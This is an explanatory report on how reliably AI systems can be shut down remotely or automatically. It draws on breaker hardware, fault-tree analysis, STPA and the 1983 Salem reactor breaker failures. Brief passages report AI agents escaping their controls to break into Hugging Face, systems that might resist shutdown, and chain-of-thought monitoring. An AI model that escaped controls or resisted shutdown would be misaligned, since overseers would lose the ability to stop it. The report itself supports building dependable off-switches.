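# Remote and automatic shutdown of AI systems: reliability and failure modes

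## What a shutdown mechanism is made of

An AI system is a program running on computers. People can stop it by cutting power to those computers, ending the program, or removing the network connections and permissions it needs to act. A shutdown mechanism is the equipment and procedure they have prepared for doing this in an emergency. The simplest kind is a button on the wall of the computer room. An operator may also be able to send the stop command from another building, or may install a device that stops the system automatically, for instance when the room gets too hot. Industrial plants had all of these long before AI companies became interested in them, and their engineers have methods for estimating how often such a mechanism will work when needed.

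*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities from a conference of AI scientists, defines an off-switch as a mechanism for "the effective shutdown of a system". It gives two reasons why shutdown can be hard. A system may run on many machines at once, and it may be in the middle of a task, such as driving, that something else has to take over. Systems that act to prevent their own shutdown would add another difficulty, but the challenge Song and colleagues put first is building reliable mechanisms and fitting them into real systems.

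In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had escaped their controls and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Axios recounts in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Days later, two members of the US House proposed a bill that would let homeland security officials order companies to shut down dangerous models, as Rozen (2026) reported in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*.

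### From danger to standstill

To shut down an AI system, people or automated systems must detect the danger, decide to stop, transmit the command, actuate it (turn it into a physical or software action) and confirm that the AI system has stopped. These five stages make up the shutdown path.

UC San Diego's *Emergency Power Off* describes a server room with an emergency button at each exit door. Each button has a cover to guard against accidental presses, and any of them cuts the power to everything in the room. Suppose a visitor detects a problem by smelling burning. The instructions tell the visitor to find the support staff in the hallway next door and to press the button only if no staff are available, so the staff make the decision whenever they are available. In a typical installation, pressing the button sends an electrical signal to a circuit breaker, a switch built to interrupt heavy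 currents. A coil inside the breaker releases its mechanism, the contacts part, and the racks go dark, which confirms that the power is off. The coil is the actuator, the device that turns a command into an action. The breaker is the final element, the last component in the path and the one that cuts the power.

A software shutdown mechanism has the same parts as one that opens a breaker: a command, a link that carries it and a component that must act on it. Axios describes a Salesforce product that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs for its work.

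If any stage up to actuation fails, the system keeps running. If confirmation fails, the system may well have stopped, but nobody can be sure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require a company to confirm that it has carried out an order, after which officials would check.

### Who or what gives the command

A local manual control is a handle or button that a person operates on site. A remote trigger is a stop command that a person sends over a communication link. An automatic trigger is a stop command that a device issues when a preset condition is met. These three differ in some stages of the shutdown path and can be identical in others.

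| Stage | Local manual control | Remote trigger | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | A person in the room notices trouble | A person elsewhere reads instruments or alarms | A sensor or monitoring program measures something |
| Decide | That person, or staff nearby | The person elsewhere | A limit that somebody chose beforehand |
| Transmit | A short wire, or the handle itself | A network, radio or telephone link | A wire or network link from the sensor |
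| Actuate | The handle, or a coil in the breaker | Often the same coil | Often the same coil |
| Confirm | The person looks | A signal has to come back | A signal has to come back, and somebody has to read it |

Remote shutdown mainly lengthens the transmission path, and it makes detection and confirmation depend on instruments. Automatic shutdown replaces the person in detection and requires someone to make the decision in advance. For example, whoever sets a thermostat to trip at a certain temperature has decided, perhaps years ahead, what to do when it gets that hot and nobody is there. Neither remote operation nor automation makes actuation more reliable unless the designer adds a second actuator.

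Two triggers can easily share one actuator. Hewlett-Packard's *Preparing For Installation*, which gives wiring instructions for the company's older computers, calls for a power panel with "a shunt-trip wired to an emergency shut-off switch and a thermostat device". A shunt-trip is a coil that opens a breaker. The wall switch is a local manual control, and the thermostat is an automatic trigger that responds when the room is too hot to be safe. Another manual repeats the instruction under the heading *Define E-Stop Requirements* and adds that electrical codes commonly require the button to cut the airflow as well as the power.

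The thermostat can cut the power when nobody is in the building, whereas the wall switch needs someone to press it. But it responds only to overheating, and it opens the breaker through the same coil as the switch, so a burnt-out coil disables both. A faulty thermostat can also trip the breaker on a cool day and shut down the whole room unnecessarily. The arrangement is not unique to one computer maker. The *Shunt Trip* entry in a breaker manual describes a coil that is usually operated by a switch or pushbutton and that protective relays may also operate automatically.

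AI companies have begun to mix the types in a similar way. OpenAI told Axios that an AI monitor reads its agents' chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts, and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Detection is automatic, but a person still decides whether to stop the activity, and the default is to pause it. OpenAI's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", which would remove staff from that decision.

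### How power reaches a data hall

The most direct way to stop a computer is to cut its electricity. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, who says a local cutoff is probably technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." That seems right for one machine, but in a data hall, a large room of servers in racks, the effect depends heavily on which cable is unplugged.

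Power normally arrives from the utility through transformers and switchgear, then passes through a battery-backed uninterruptible power supply (UPS) to distribution units. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Know the electrical, power components in a data center* explains that separate breakers in these units feed the individual racks. Generators stand by in case the utility fails. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the grid, explains in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the UPS takes over at once when the grid voltage falters. Its batteries last long enough to cover a brief disturbance or, in a blackout, the time a generator needs to start. Some halls have central UPS units of 2 to 5 megawatts each, while others have many small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks. A third design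 stores energy in a flywheel that keeps the supply going while a diesel engine starts.

All this equipment is there to keep the computers running when the grid fails. On 22 July 2026, a 230-kilovolt line failed in Northern Virginia, and data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts left the grid without warning and switched to their own backup power, according to PJM, the regional grid operator. To PJM, this looked like an enormous load switching off, but the servers could keep running on backup power.

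NERC found that an automatic trigger caused most of the load loss in a smaller event in July 2024. Many data centres had controls that counted voltage disturbances and, typically after three within a minute, switched the hall to backup power until a person reconnected it by hand. The utility's equipment repeatedly tried to restore a faulty line, and each attempt caused another voltage dip. At the third, about 1,260 megawatts of demand left the grid for hours, although no utility operator had disconnected anything. These controls have a sensor, a limit and an actuator, like any automatic shutdown, but they are designed to protect the computers from an interruption.

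A 2025 Texas law goes further and lets the state's grid operator remotely disconnect data centres from the grid when it is under extreme stress. Inside Climate News notes in *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* that this power has been nicknamed the "kill switch". Utility Dive reported that new loads of 75 megawatts or more must install shutoff equipment before they can connect. The mechanism is a weak way to stop computation, however, because the law is meant to relieve the grid. One provision of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* requires large customers either to run their backup generators or to reduce their load, so a data centre that starts its generators complies with that provision and can keep computing.

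A breaker meant to stop the computers has to sit between them and every source of backup power. If the racks contain their own batteries, even a breaker at the entrance to the hall leaves the servers running until those batteries drain, unless the stop command also reaches the batteries.

A simple example is a data hall whose batteries and generator all lie upstream of one main breaker. The racks have no batteries of their own, and the AI system runs nowhere else, so opening the breaker stops everything. Real deployments are rarely this simple, but the example makes it easier to see what each added trigger contributes. Any figures for the hall are illustrative.

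### Two coils that open a breaker

A person standing at the main breaker can open it with its handle. Opening it from farther away requires an actuator, and the two common types behave in opposite ways when their wiring fails.

A shunt-trip coil sits idle until it receives power. Schneider Electric's *Voltage Trip Releases* gives the threshold as 70 per cent of the coil's rated voltage, and the company's *What is the difference between a shunt and undervoltage trip* says a pulse of about 20 milliseconds is enough.

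An undervoltage release trips a circuit breaker when the release loses power. Schneider Electric's *How does an undervoltage accessory trip a circuit breaker?* describes it as a coil and a plunger. The coil holds the plunger back while current flows. When the voltage drops too low, the plunger springs out and pushes a lever that trips the breaker. The version Schneider Electric specifies always trips below 35 per cent of rated voltage, never trips above 70 per cent, and may or may not trip in between. The breaker will not close again until the voltage is back to 85 per cent.

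If the wire between the button and the coil is cut, a shunt-trip leaves the hall running, and the fault stays hidden until somebody presses the button. With an undervoltage release, the same cut shuts off the hall's power immediately. Schneider Electric therefore recommends the undervoltage type for fail-safe emergency stops, where the loss of the mechanism's own supply also stops the machine. Hewlett-Packard's instruction specifies a shunt-trip, so losing the control supply would disable both the wall switch and the thermostat without warning.

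*Introduction to the Shunt Trip Circuit Breaker* describes a scenario in which a shunt-trip without power could hurt someone. A factory loses power, and while its backup generator is still starting, an operator presses the emergency stop on a machine. The shunt-trip has no electricity, so the breaker stays closed. The operator resets the button, and when the generator comes on, the machine starts up. An undervoltage release would have opened the breaker as soon as the power failed. A data hall whose shunt-trip depends on the utility supply has the same weakness during a blackout, when its servers are running on batteries. A control supply with its own battery would remove this weakness.

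The drawback of the undervoltage release is that a loose connection or a dip in the control supply opens the breaker just as the button does. Manufacturers sell delay units to reduce these accidental trips. Schneider Electric's lets the release ignore dips shorter than 200 milliseconds, and the breaker manual with the *Shunt Trip* entry describes one with an adjustable delay of two to six seconds. A longer delay tolerates longer dips, but it also postpones an intended stop if the command works by cutting the same supply.

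The principle behind the breaker's plunger also works in software and over a network. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that AI chips could require a message every minute and stop operating without it. Engineers call such a repeated signal a heartbeat.

### Failure on demand and false shutdown

The contrast between the coils is an example of a more general one. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* sorts the main failures of industrial safety systems into two types: failing to perform on demand and performing without a demand. A failure on demand leaves the AI system running after someone has asked it to stop. A false shutdown, which engineers call a spurious trip, stops the AI system when no shutdown was called for.

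Design choices that reduce one kind of fault often increase another. Fail-safe design reduces hidden faults but, according to *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems*, may also make a system prone to tripping for no reason. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, list the harms of such trips as lost production, stress on components and hazards while the plant restarts. For an AI system, the equivalent might be losing a customer's half-finished work or, in the driving example, leaving a vehicle with nothing in control of it.

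The two failures are also measured in different units. The standard measures in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability* include the average probability of failure on demand and the spurious trip rate. A probability of failure on demand of 0.01 means that the mechanism fails to respond to one genuine demand in a hundred, on average. For a whole shutdown path, this figure has to include cases where nobody noticed the danger or nobody dared to act, as well as stuck breakers and dead coils. The spurious trip rate is a frequency, such as the number of false shutdowns per year, and false shutdowns keep accumulating even if a genuine emergency never comes.

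Whether a remote or automatic trigger is worth adding depends on how many missed stops it prevents, how many false shutdowns it causes, and how much harm each does. Suppose the imaginary hall faces one genuine emergency every ten years, and that with only a button its shutdown path has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01. An automatic trigger halves this to 0.005 but causes one false shutdown every five years. Each year, on average, the trigger prevents 0.1 × 0.005 = 0.0005 missed stops and adds 0.2 false shutdowns, or 400 false shutdowns for every missed stop prevented. The trigger is therefore worth having only if a missed stop does more than 400 times the harm of a false shutdown.

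In general, the break-even ratio is s / (D × Δp), where s is the number of added false shutdowns a year, D is the number of emergencies a year and Δp is the reduction in the probability of failure on demand. If the hall faces an emergency once a year instead of once every ten years, the ratio falls from 400 to 40 with no change to the equipment. An operator who believes that a missed stop could be catastrophic will accept either ratio, but an operator whose hall supports a hospital may find both unacceptable.

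## How a fault tree describes an off-switch

The break-even calculation for the imaginary hall assumed a 0.01 probability of failure on demand, which was an arbitrary round number. To estimate this probability for a real mechanism, engineers often draw a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of component failures that cause it. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the method in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman missile. Boeing improved it, and a large American study of reactor safety extended it.

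Two government handbooks explain the method at length. *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) grew out of a training course at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and became a textbook for engineers in many other industries. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) updates it for NASA.

### Working back from the unwanted event

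The analyst begins with the top event, the unwanted outcome, and describes both what goes wrong and when. For the hall, the top event is "the hall is still powered when the time limit ends". The length of the limit matters because a guard can probably walk to the breaker in ten minutes, but hardly anybody could get there in thirty seconds.

The analyst then writes down the immediate causes of the top event and the immediate causes of those, stopping at parts for which failure data exist. Symbols called gates join each event to its causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough to produce the event, while an AND gate means that all of them have to occur. In an example from Vesely and colleagues, a plant has two diesel generators and a battery, and it loses all its on-site direct-current power only if all three fail.

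The hall has two ways of opening its breaker. Somebody on site can pull the handle, or an operator elsewhere can send a command that energises the shunt-trip coil. Its tree looks like this:

```
The hall is still powered when the time limit ends
└── OR
    ├── B: the breaker sticks
    └── AND
        ├── H: nobody opens the handle in time
        └── R: the remote path fails
```

B has its own branch because the handle and the coil both work by opening the same breaker. If the breaker's contacts have welded together, neither can open it.

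A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any one of them were left out. The hall has two minimal cut sets, {B} and {H, R}. An engineer can learn from them before putting in any numbers. A cut set with one member, such as {B}, identifies a single part whose failure defeats the whole mechanism, and adding more triggers to the hall will not remove {B} from the list.

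A fault tree covers only its own top event, so a false shutdown of the same hall would need a separate tree. That tree would have different gates, because a single faulty trigger could cause a false shutdown.

### One trigger and then two

To calculate the probability of the top event, the analyst needs a probability for each event at the bottom. Let B be 0.001, H be 0.05 and R be 0.02. The values for H and R are illustrative. The value for B matches the failure rate for circuit breakers, about 1 failure to operate in 1,000 demands, in a table in the 1981 handbook drawn from the reactor safety study.

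If two events are independent, meaning that one does not make the other more or less likely, the probability that both occur (an AND gate) is P(A) × P(B). The probability that at least one occurs (an OR gate) is P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B). When the probabilities are small, analysts usually leave out the last term because it is tiny. This rare-event approximation slightly overstates the risk. Vesely and colleagues put the error at no more than about a tenth when the result is below 0.1.

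| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Calculation | Failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle only | {B}, {H} | 0.001 + 0.05 | 5.1% |
| Remote trigger only | {B}, {R} | 0.001 + 0.02 | 2.1% |
| Both | {B}, {H, R} | 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.02 | 0.2% |

With only the handle, about 51 emergencies in 1,000 end with the hall still running. Adding the remote trigger brings this down to 2.

A single stuck breaker stops both triggers from working, so the figure in the last row, where both have to fail, is not the product of their separate failure rates. The handle alone fails 5.1 per cent of the time and the remote trigger alone 2.1 per cent. Multiplying these gives 0.11 per cent, only about half the right answer, because it counts the breaker as having to stick twice, once for each trigger.

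The algebra of events avoids this mistake. Write + for "or" and · for "and". The top event T occurs when the handle path and the remote path both fail, and each of them fails if the breaker sticks:

T = (B + H) · (B + R) = B·B + B·R + H·B + H·R = B + H·R

"B and B" is just B. The terms B·R and H·B drop out because B alone is enough. The remaining terms are the minimal cut sets. In a tree with hundreds of events, where the same power supply may appear on a dozen branches, software does this reduction before anyone multiplies probabilities.

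### Inside the remote path

R has been a single number so far, but a command sent from another building passes through several pieces of equipment. The tree can show their failures as five causes under an OR gate, because any one of them stops the command. The probabilities below are again illustrative, chosen to add up to 0.02.

| Part of the remote path | How it might fail | Probability | Probability that the handle also goes unused |
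|---|---|---|---|
| Console | The operator's screen has frozen | 0.003 | 0.00015 |
| Login | The operator's password has expired | 0.004 | 0.00020 |
| Network | The link to the hall is down | 0.008 | 0.00040 |
| Coil supply | The shunt-trip has no power | 0.003 | 0.00015 |
| Coil | The winding has burnt out | 0.002 | 0.00010 |
| Total | | 0.020 | 0.00100 |

The cut set {H, R} has become five: {H, console}, {H, login} and so on. The total has not changed, because R has only been broken into its parts. But the table makes it easier to see how much a more elaborate remote path adds to the chance of failure. Suppose the company decides that a second person must approve every remote stop, and that the approval server is unavailable 0.5 per cent of the time. R rises from 0.02 to 0.025. In a hall that has only the remote trigger, failure on demand rises by the full half a percentage point, from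 2.1 to 2.6 per cent. In a hall that also has the handle, it rises from 0.2 to 0.225 per cent, because the approval server matters only in the one emergency in twenty when nobody opens the handle.

Each part added to the remote path is therefore another way for that path to fail, but it adds little to the overall risk as long as a working handle sits beside the path under the AND gate. This is a reason to keep the handle when a remote system is installed. If a company removes the handle because it considers the new system more reliable, the chance of a failed shutdown rises from 0.2 per cent to 2.1 per cent.

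Vesely and colleagues distinguish active components, which have to change state or produce a signal, from passive ones such as cables and pipes. Active components generally fail more than once in 10,000 demands, and passive ones are commonly a hundred or a thousand times more reliable. Trouble in the remote path is therefore usually more likely to come from a relay or a server than from the cable between them.

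The figure for R also leaves out the possibility that the operator at the console hasn't noticed the emergency or doesn't want to stop the hall. H includes the corresponding human failures on site, which is partly why it is larger.

### Which part to improve

Analysts rank the events in a tree with importance measures, of which the two best known give different answers for the hall.

The Fussell-Vesely importance of an event is the share of the total risk that comes from cut sets containing it. With both triggers in place, the total is 0.002 and {B} contributes 0.001, so the breaker's importance is 50 per cent. The other 0.001 comes from {H, R}, so H and R each have an importance of 50 per cent too. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because H and R belong to the same cut set. The network, considered alone, accounts for 20 per cent.

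Birnbaum importance measures how sensitive the probability of the top event is to one event. The analyst calculates that probability twice, once with the event certain to happen and once with it certain not to happen, and subtracts the second result from the first. This gives 0.051 − 0.001 = 0.05 for the remote path and 0.021 − 0.001 = 0.02 for the handle. For the breaker it gives 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, because the top event is certain if the breaker sticks.

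| Event | Probability | Fussell-Vesely importance | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| B: the breaker sticks | 0.001 | 50% | 0.999 |
| H: nobody opens the handle in time | 0.05 | 50% | 0.02 |
| R: the remote path fails | 0.02 | 50% | 0.05 |

The breaker is the most reliable component in the hall, but a small deterioration in it would raise the probability of a failed shutdown the most. If its probability of sticking rose by one percentage point, the probability of failure on demand would rise by almost as much, whereas the same deterioration in the remote path would add only 0.05 percentage points.

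Stamatelatos and colleagues also recommend asking how much the risk would rise if an event were certain to occur, as a guide to contingency plans. When the hall's network link is down for maintenance, R is 1 and failure on demand goes back up to 5.1 per cent. A manager might reasonably post somebody next to the breaker until the link works again. On a night when the building is empty, H is 1 and failure on demand is 2.1 per cent.

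The measures also help in deciding whether to buy a third trigger, such as an automatic one that fails 2 per cent of the time. The second cut set becomes {H, R, A}, where A is the failure of the automatic trigger, and the set's probability is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002. The total falls from 0.2 to about 0.1 per cent, which halves the remaining risk but prevents only about one missed stop in 1,000 emergencies, whereas the remote trigger prevented 49. A fourth or fifth trigger would prevent almost no further missed stops, because all the triggers have to open the same breaker.

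The remote trigger is worth having if a missed stop does more than about 41 times the harm of a false shutdown, assuming that emergencies and false shutdowns from each added trigger are as frequent as in the earlier example. For the third trigger, this break-even ratio is about 2,000. A second breaker in series with the first would reduce the total probability of failure by about as much as the third trigger, if the two breakers did not stick for the same reason. Only both changes together would bring that probability far below 0.1 per cent.

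This conclusion depends on two numbers that nobody knows well. The handbook's range for the breaker's failure probability is roughly 0.0003 to 0.003, which puts the breaker's share of the risk anywhere from 23 to 75 per cent. If people on site are slower than assumed and H is 0.2, the total risk is 0.5 per cent, the breaker's share drops to a fifth, and the third trigger prevents about four times as many missed stops as in the base case. An operator with a good breaker and a thinly staffed building could therefore sensibly buy the third trigger, even though it is a poor purchase in the base case.

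Vesely and colleagues write that "extreme precision is not required (and is not believed!)" in a fault tree, because what matters is whether a failure rate is nearer one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses, fewer than a fifth of the events produced more than 90 per cent of the risk, and the gaps between events were so wide that better data would not have changed the ranking. The hall's ranking is less secure because its two cut sets happen to be equal.

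### Where the numbers stop holding

The tree contains only the faults the analyst thought of. Suppose an electrician ran a temporary cable around the main breaker during a repair and never removed it. The operator sends the command, the coil fires and the breaker opens, but the racks stay on. A tree that omits the cable still gives 0.2 per cent. Stamatelatos and colleagues acknowledge that a tree covers only the faults the analyst judges realistic, not all possible faults.

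The calculation also treats probabilities as constant over time. A breaker that nobody has moved for five years is more likely to stick than one that opened cleanly last week, but the tree normally uses one average value for both. Analysts usually assume that failure rates do not change as parts age.

Independence matters more, because the benefit of the second trigger comes entirely from multiplying H by R. A fire that keeps people away from the handle may also burn through the network cable, making the product too low. Vesely and colleagues warn that when a system has no single-member cut sets, its true failure probability may be far higher than the calculated one. They consider such results useful for comparing designs but not as absolute figures. The hall has a single-member cut set, so at least half of its calculated risk does not depend on assuming independence.

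The assumption that failures are independent also affects how analysts handle large trees. One example tree with 299 basic events had more than 64 million minimal cut sets. To keep the work manageable, analysts often discard the cut sets with many members, because several independent failures are very unlikely to happen at once. If the failures are not independent, some of the discarded cut sets may be the ones that matter, so the reactor safety study examined them separately for shared causes.

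Ordinary AND and OR gates also take no account of the order of events. Order matters for an off-switch because a network failure blocks the stop command only if it happens before the command reaches the coil. The NASA handbook therefore adds dynamic fault trees, with gates for events that matter only in a certain sequence, for spares that take over in turn, and for equipment that becomes unreachable when a network fails. A computer solves these trees by converting them into a Markov model, which lists the states a system can be in and the rates at which it moves between them. The resulting model is larger and harder for a person to check.

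Software fits a fault tree least well. A coil plausibly burns out by chance, and a probability of 0.002 describes that fairly. But a login server whose security certificate expires at midnight on 31 December will accept every operator before midnight and reject every operator afterwards. A failure probability of 0.004 might be correct as an average over many years and servers, but it would be wrong for this server on either day. Once the certificate has expired, neither repeating the command nor adding a second server with the same certificate helps.

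### Accidents in which nothing broke

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of fault trees. In *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that the method assumes accidents come from component failures, which suited electromechanical machines better than it suits modern ones. They describe several accidents in which every component did what its designers had specified.

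Two of them involved automatic shutdowns. The Mars Polar Lander had to switch off its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which sensors in its legs were supposed to detect. Engineers knew that unfolding the legs would also produce a brief false signal, but nobody had written this into the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. In the other, less costly case, a car rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and tow trucks had to haul the cars off at the other end.

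Leveson's alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) divides it into four steps. The analyst lists the losses and hazards to avoid, draws the system as a set of controllers and the things they control, looks for commands that could be unsafe, and works out how each might come about. A controller can be a person or a program. It sends commands, gets feedback, and relies on a "process model", its picture of the system's state.

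The third step uses a checklist of four kinds of unsafe command from *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013). The examples below apply each kind to a stop command. All are invented except the factory restart described earlier.

| Kind of unsafe command | A stop command |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | The console wrongly shows the hall as already dark, so the operator sends nothing |
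| Given when it is unsafe | The operator cuts the power while the AI system is steering vehicles |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Staff disconnect the hall from the network to isolate the AI system, and the stop command can then no longer reach the coil |
| Ends too soon or lasts too long | The factory operator resets the emergency stop before the breaker has opened |

In the fourth step, the analyst looks for causes throughout the control loop. Those in *Developing STPA Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) include a wrong process model, late or missing feedback, faulty sensors and actuators, and conflicting commands from another controller. Conflicting commands are a real possibility in a data hall, where much of the equipment exists to keep the servers running. A program that restarts interrupted jobs might undo a software stop within seconds, even if neither program malfunctioned.

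A safeguard against accidental commands can also block deliberate ones. Leveson and Thomas describe an airliner whose software let the pilots use the thrust reversers, which slow the aircraft after landing, only when it detected that the aircraft was on the ground. On a very wet runway, the wheels skimmed over the water, so the software's conditions for "on the ground" were not met, and the aircraft ran off the end. The approval server in the remote path could similarly block a deliberate shutdown if its rules for a valid stop request did not cover the emergency that occurred.

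### What each method is good for

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, at lower cost. They advocate the method, and for these comparisons they refer readers to presentations at their own workshops. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson is more restrained and says that scientific comparisons with the older tools are only beginning. The examples show that STPA can reveal problems that a search for broken parts would miss, but not how often a competent fault-tree analyst would have missed them.

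NASA's handbook, published sixteen years before the *STPA Handbook*, already contains much of how a defender of fault trees would answer Leveson. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human and software errors as events in a tree, and their dynamic gates can represent loops, such as a cooling system that needs power from a power system that needs cooling. They report that fault trees have repeatedly exposed weaknesses that some of the best safety engineers had missed. Early in the Apollo project, after a calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of bringing astronauts home, NASA turned to qualitative methods. It saw the need for quantitative analysis only after the Challenger accident of 1986.

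The method has always covered more than broken parts. Vesely and colleagues distinguish a failure, where a component does not work, from a fault, which also covers a component that works properly at the wrong moment. Their example is General Beauregard, who sent three successive messages to an officer during the American Civil War. All three messengers arrived, but in the wrong order, and the battle went worse as a result. The Mars lander's engines would fit the same category. Fault trees therefore seem able to represent such events, contrary to the complaint that they cannot, but nothing in the method prompts the analyst to look for them, whereas the checklist in STPA does.

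Leveson defines risk by how well the controls enforce safety constraints, rather than by the probability of failures. STPA can therefore show that a stop command might arrive out of order, but not how much a second trigger would reduce the probability of failure on demand. Without that number, an analyst cannot calculate the break-even ratio for choosing between a manual and a remote stop. Leveson presents STPA as an extension of the older assumptions about accidents, not a replacement for them, and fault tree analysis and STPA can be used one after the other.

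The out-of-order command in the table is a good case for doing so. Once the analyst has found it with STPA, they can add it to the fault tree as a sixth cause under R. If staff disconnect the network first only when they are flustered, its probability might be 0.01, which would raise the hall's probability of failure on demand from 0.2 to 0.25 per cent. But if the written emergency procedure tells them to disconnect the network first, they will do it every time. The probability of R is then 1, and the hall's probability of failure returns to 5.1 per cent, the same as without the remote trigger. The company could fix this by swapping two lines of the procedure.

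## When a second trigger helps: redundancy and shared causes of failure

Adding a remote trigger to the imaginary hall cut its failures on demand from 5.1 to 0.2 per cent. That improvement came from redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same job. As an argument for adding a trigger to an off-switch, redundancy has three premises:

1. The existing shutdown path sometimes fails.
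2. The new path works in at least some of the emergencies in which the existing one fails.
3. Installing the new path does not make the existing one fail more often.

If all three premises hold, the hall will miss fewer stops. Nobody doubts that the existing path sometimes fails, but the other two premises need checking. If the two paths tend to fail together, the company gets less protection than it paid for, though the hall still stops at least as reliably as before. If the new path interferes with the old one, the hall can become less reliable at stopping than it was with one path.

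### When both paths fail together

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several components that are meant to back each other up. The cause is usually something the components share, such as their design, the room they are in or the crew that maintains them. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, credit the nuclear industry with leading the work on the problem. American regulators once believed that a reactor would fail to shut down in an emergency less than once in a million years, because its shutdown equipment had so many duplicates. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), an advisory committee objected in 1969 that common-cause failures might make the equipment much less reliable.

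The beta-factor model is the simplest way to quantify shared causes of failure. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines β as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. The remaining 1 − β comes from the component's own random failures.

Suppose that a tenth of the remote path's failures come from causes that also block the handle, such as a fire in the corridor that carries the network cable. The shared cause, C, then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Fire was already one of the reasons why nobody might reach the handle, so C accounts for 0.002 of H too. That leaves 0.048 for the handle's other troubles and 0.018 for those of the remote path. The hall now fails to stop if the breaker sticks, if C occurs, or if both paths fail for separate reasons:

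0.001 + 0.002 + 0.048 × 0.018 = 0.0039

Failure on demand has roughly doubled, from 0.2 to 0.39 per cent. The same calculation for other values of β gives the following results.

| Share of remote-path failures that also block the handle (β) | Failure on demand | Missed stops prevented per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20% | 49 |
| 1% | 0.22% | 49 |
| 10% | 0.39% | 47 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 40 |
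| 100% | 2.1% | 30 |

Even with this doubling, the remote trigger prevents 47 missed stops in 1,000 emergencies, down from 49. It would still prevent 30 if every failure of the remote path also blocked the handle, because the handle usually fails for reasons that do not affect the remote path, such as an empty building.

The model is crude. PTC's *Beta Factor Model* notes that the model assumes a common cause disables every component in the group, so it cannot represent a cause that disables three valves out of four. It also suits identical components better than different ones such as a handle and a network link, which is why β here refers only to the remote path's failures. For its reactor studies, the NRC used a more detailed model that gives separate probabilities to two, three or more components failing together.

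In its study of Westinghouse reactors, the NRC estimated that an undervoltage coil in a shutdown breaker fails about 2.5 times in 10,000 demands. If two such coils were independent, both would fail about 6 times in 100 million demands. The estimate for both failing from a shared cause is about 1 in 100,000, more than 150 times higher, although shared causes account for only about 4 per cent of each coil's failures. When components are reliable, even a small β can account for most double failures, because the chance of two independent failures is the product of two small probabilities, and the chance of a shared failure is not reduced in this way.

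### The breakers at Salem

In February 1983, two breakers meant to back each other up failed together at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey. The electrical power that held up the reactor's control rods passed through both breakers in series. Opening either one would cut the power, dropping the rods into the core and shutting down the reactor.

NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012* describes two failures of automatic shutdown at the same reactor. On 22 February, with the reactor at 20 per cent power, the water level in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. The operators were already worried about the falling level and shut the reactor down by hand about three seconds later. Investigators looked into why the operators had done so but missed the failure of both breakers, and the plant started up again. On 25 February,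 at 12 per cent power, both breakers again failed to open on the automatic signal, and the operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later.

According to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem. Another lesson in operating experience*, no American commercial reactor had failed to shut down automatically on a valid signal before the two events at Salem. The reactor was at low power both times and suffered no damage.

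Each breaker had both coils described earlier, an undervoltage release and a shunt-trip. The automatic signal only cut the current to the undervoltage release. The manual switch cut that current too, but it also energised the shunt-trip, which opened the breakers.

At Salem, the undervoltage releases lost power as intended, but the moving parts that should then have pushed the breakers open got stuck. The fail-safe design of these coils protected against a cut wire, but not against this kind of mechanical failure. *Salem Restart Status Report* (Dircks, 1983) lists the likely contributors as dirt, wear, corrosion, too little lubrication, and more frequent use than the designers had intended. Friction could hold the latch in place or weaken its push on the bar that trips the breaker. The manufacturer expected that bar to need no more than 31 ounces of force, but one of the six breakers inspectors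 measured needed 38.

The two breakers were the same model, and nobody had done preventive maintenance on either since the plant installed them. A repair may also have been a shared cause. After a breaker on Salem's other reactor failed to open in January 1983, staff cleaned and lubricated the undervoltage releases on all of Unit 1's breakers while a manufacturer's representative supervised. Dircks names corrosion from improper lubrication during that work as a possible contributor. Both breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

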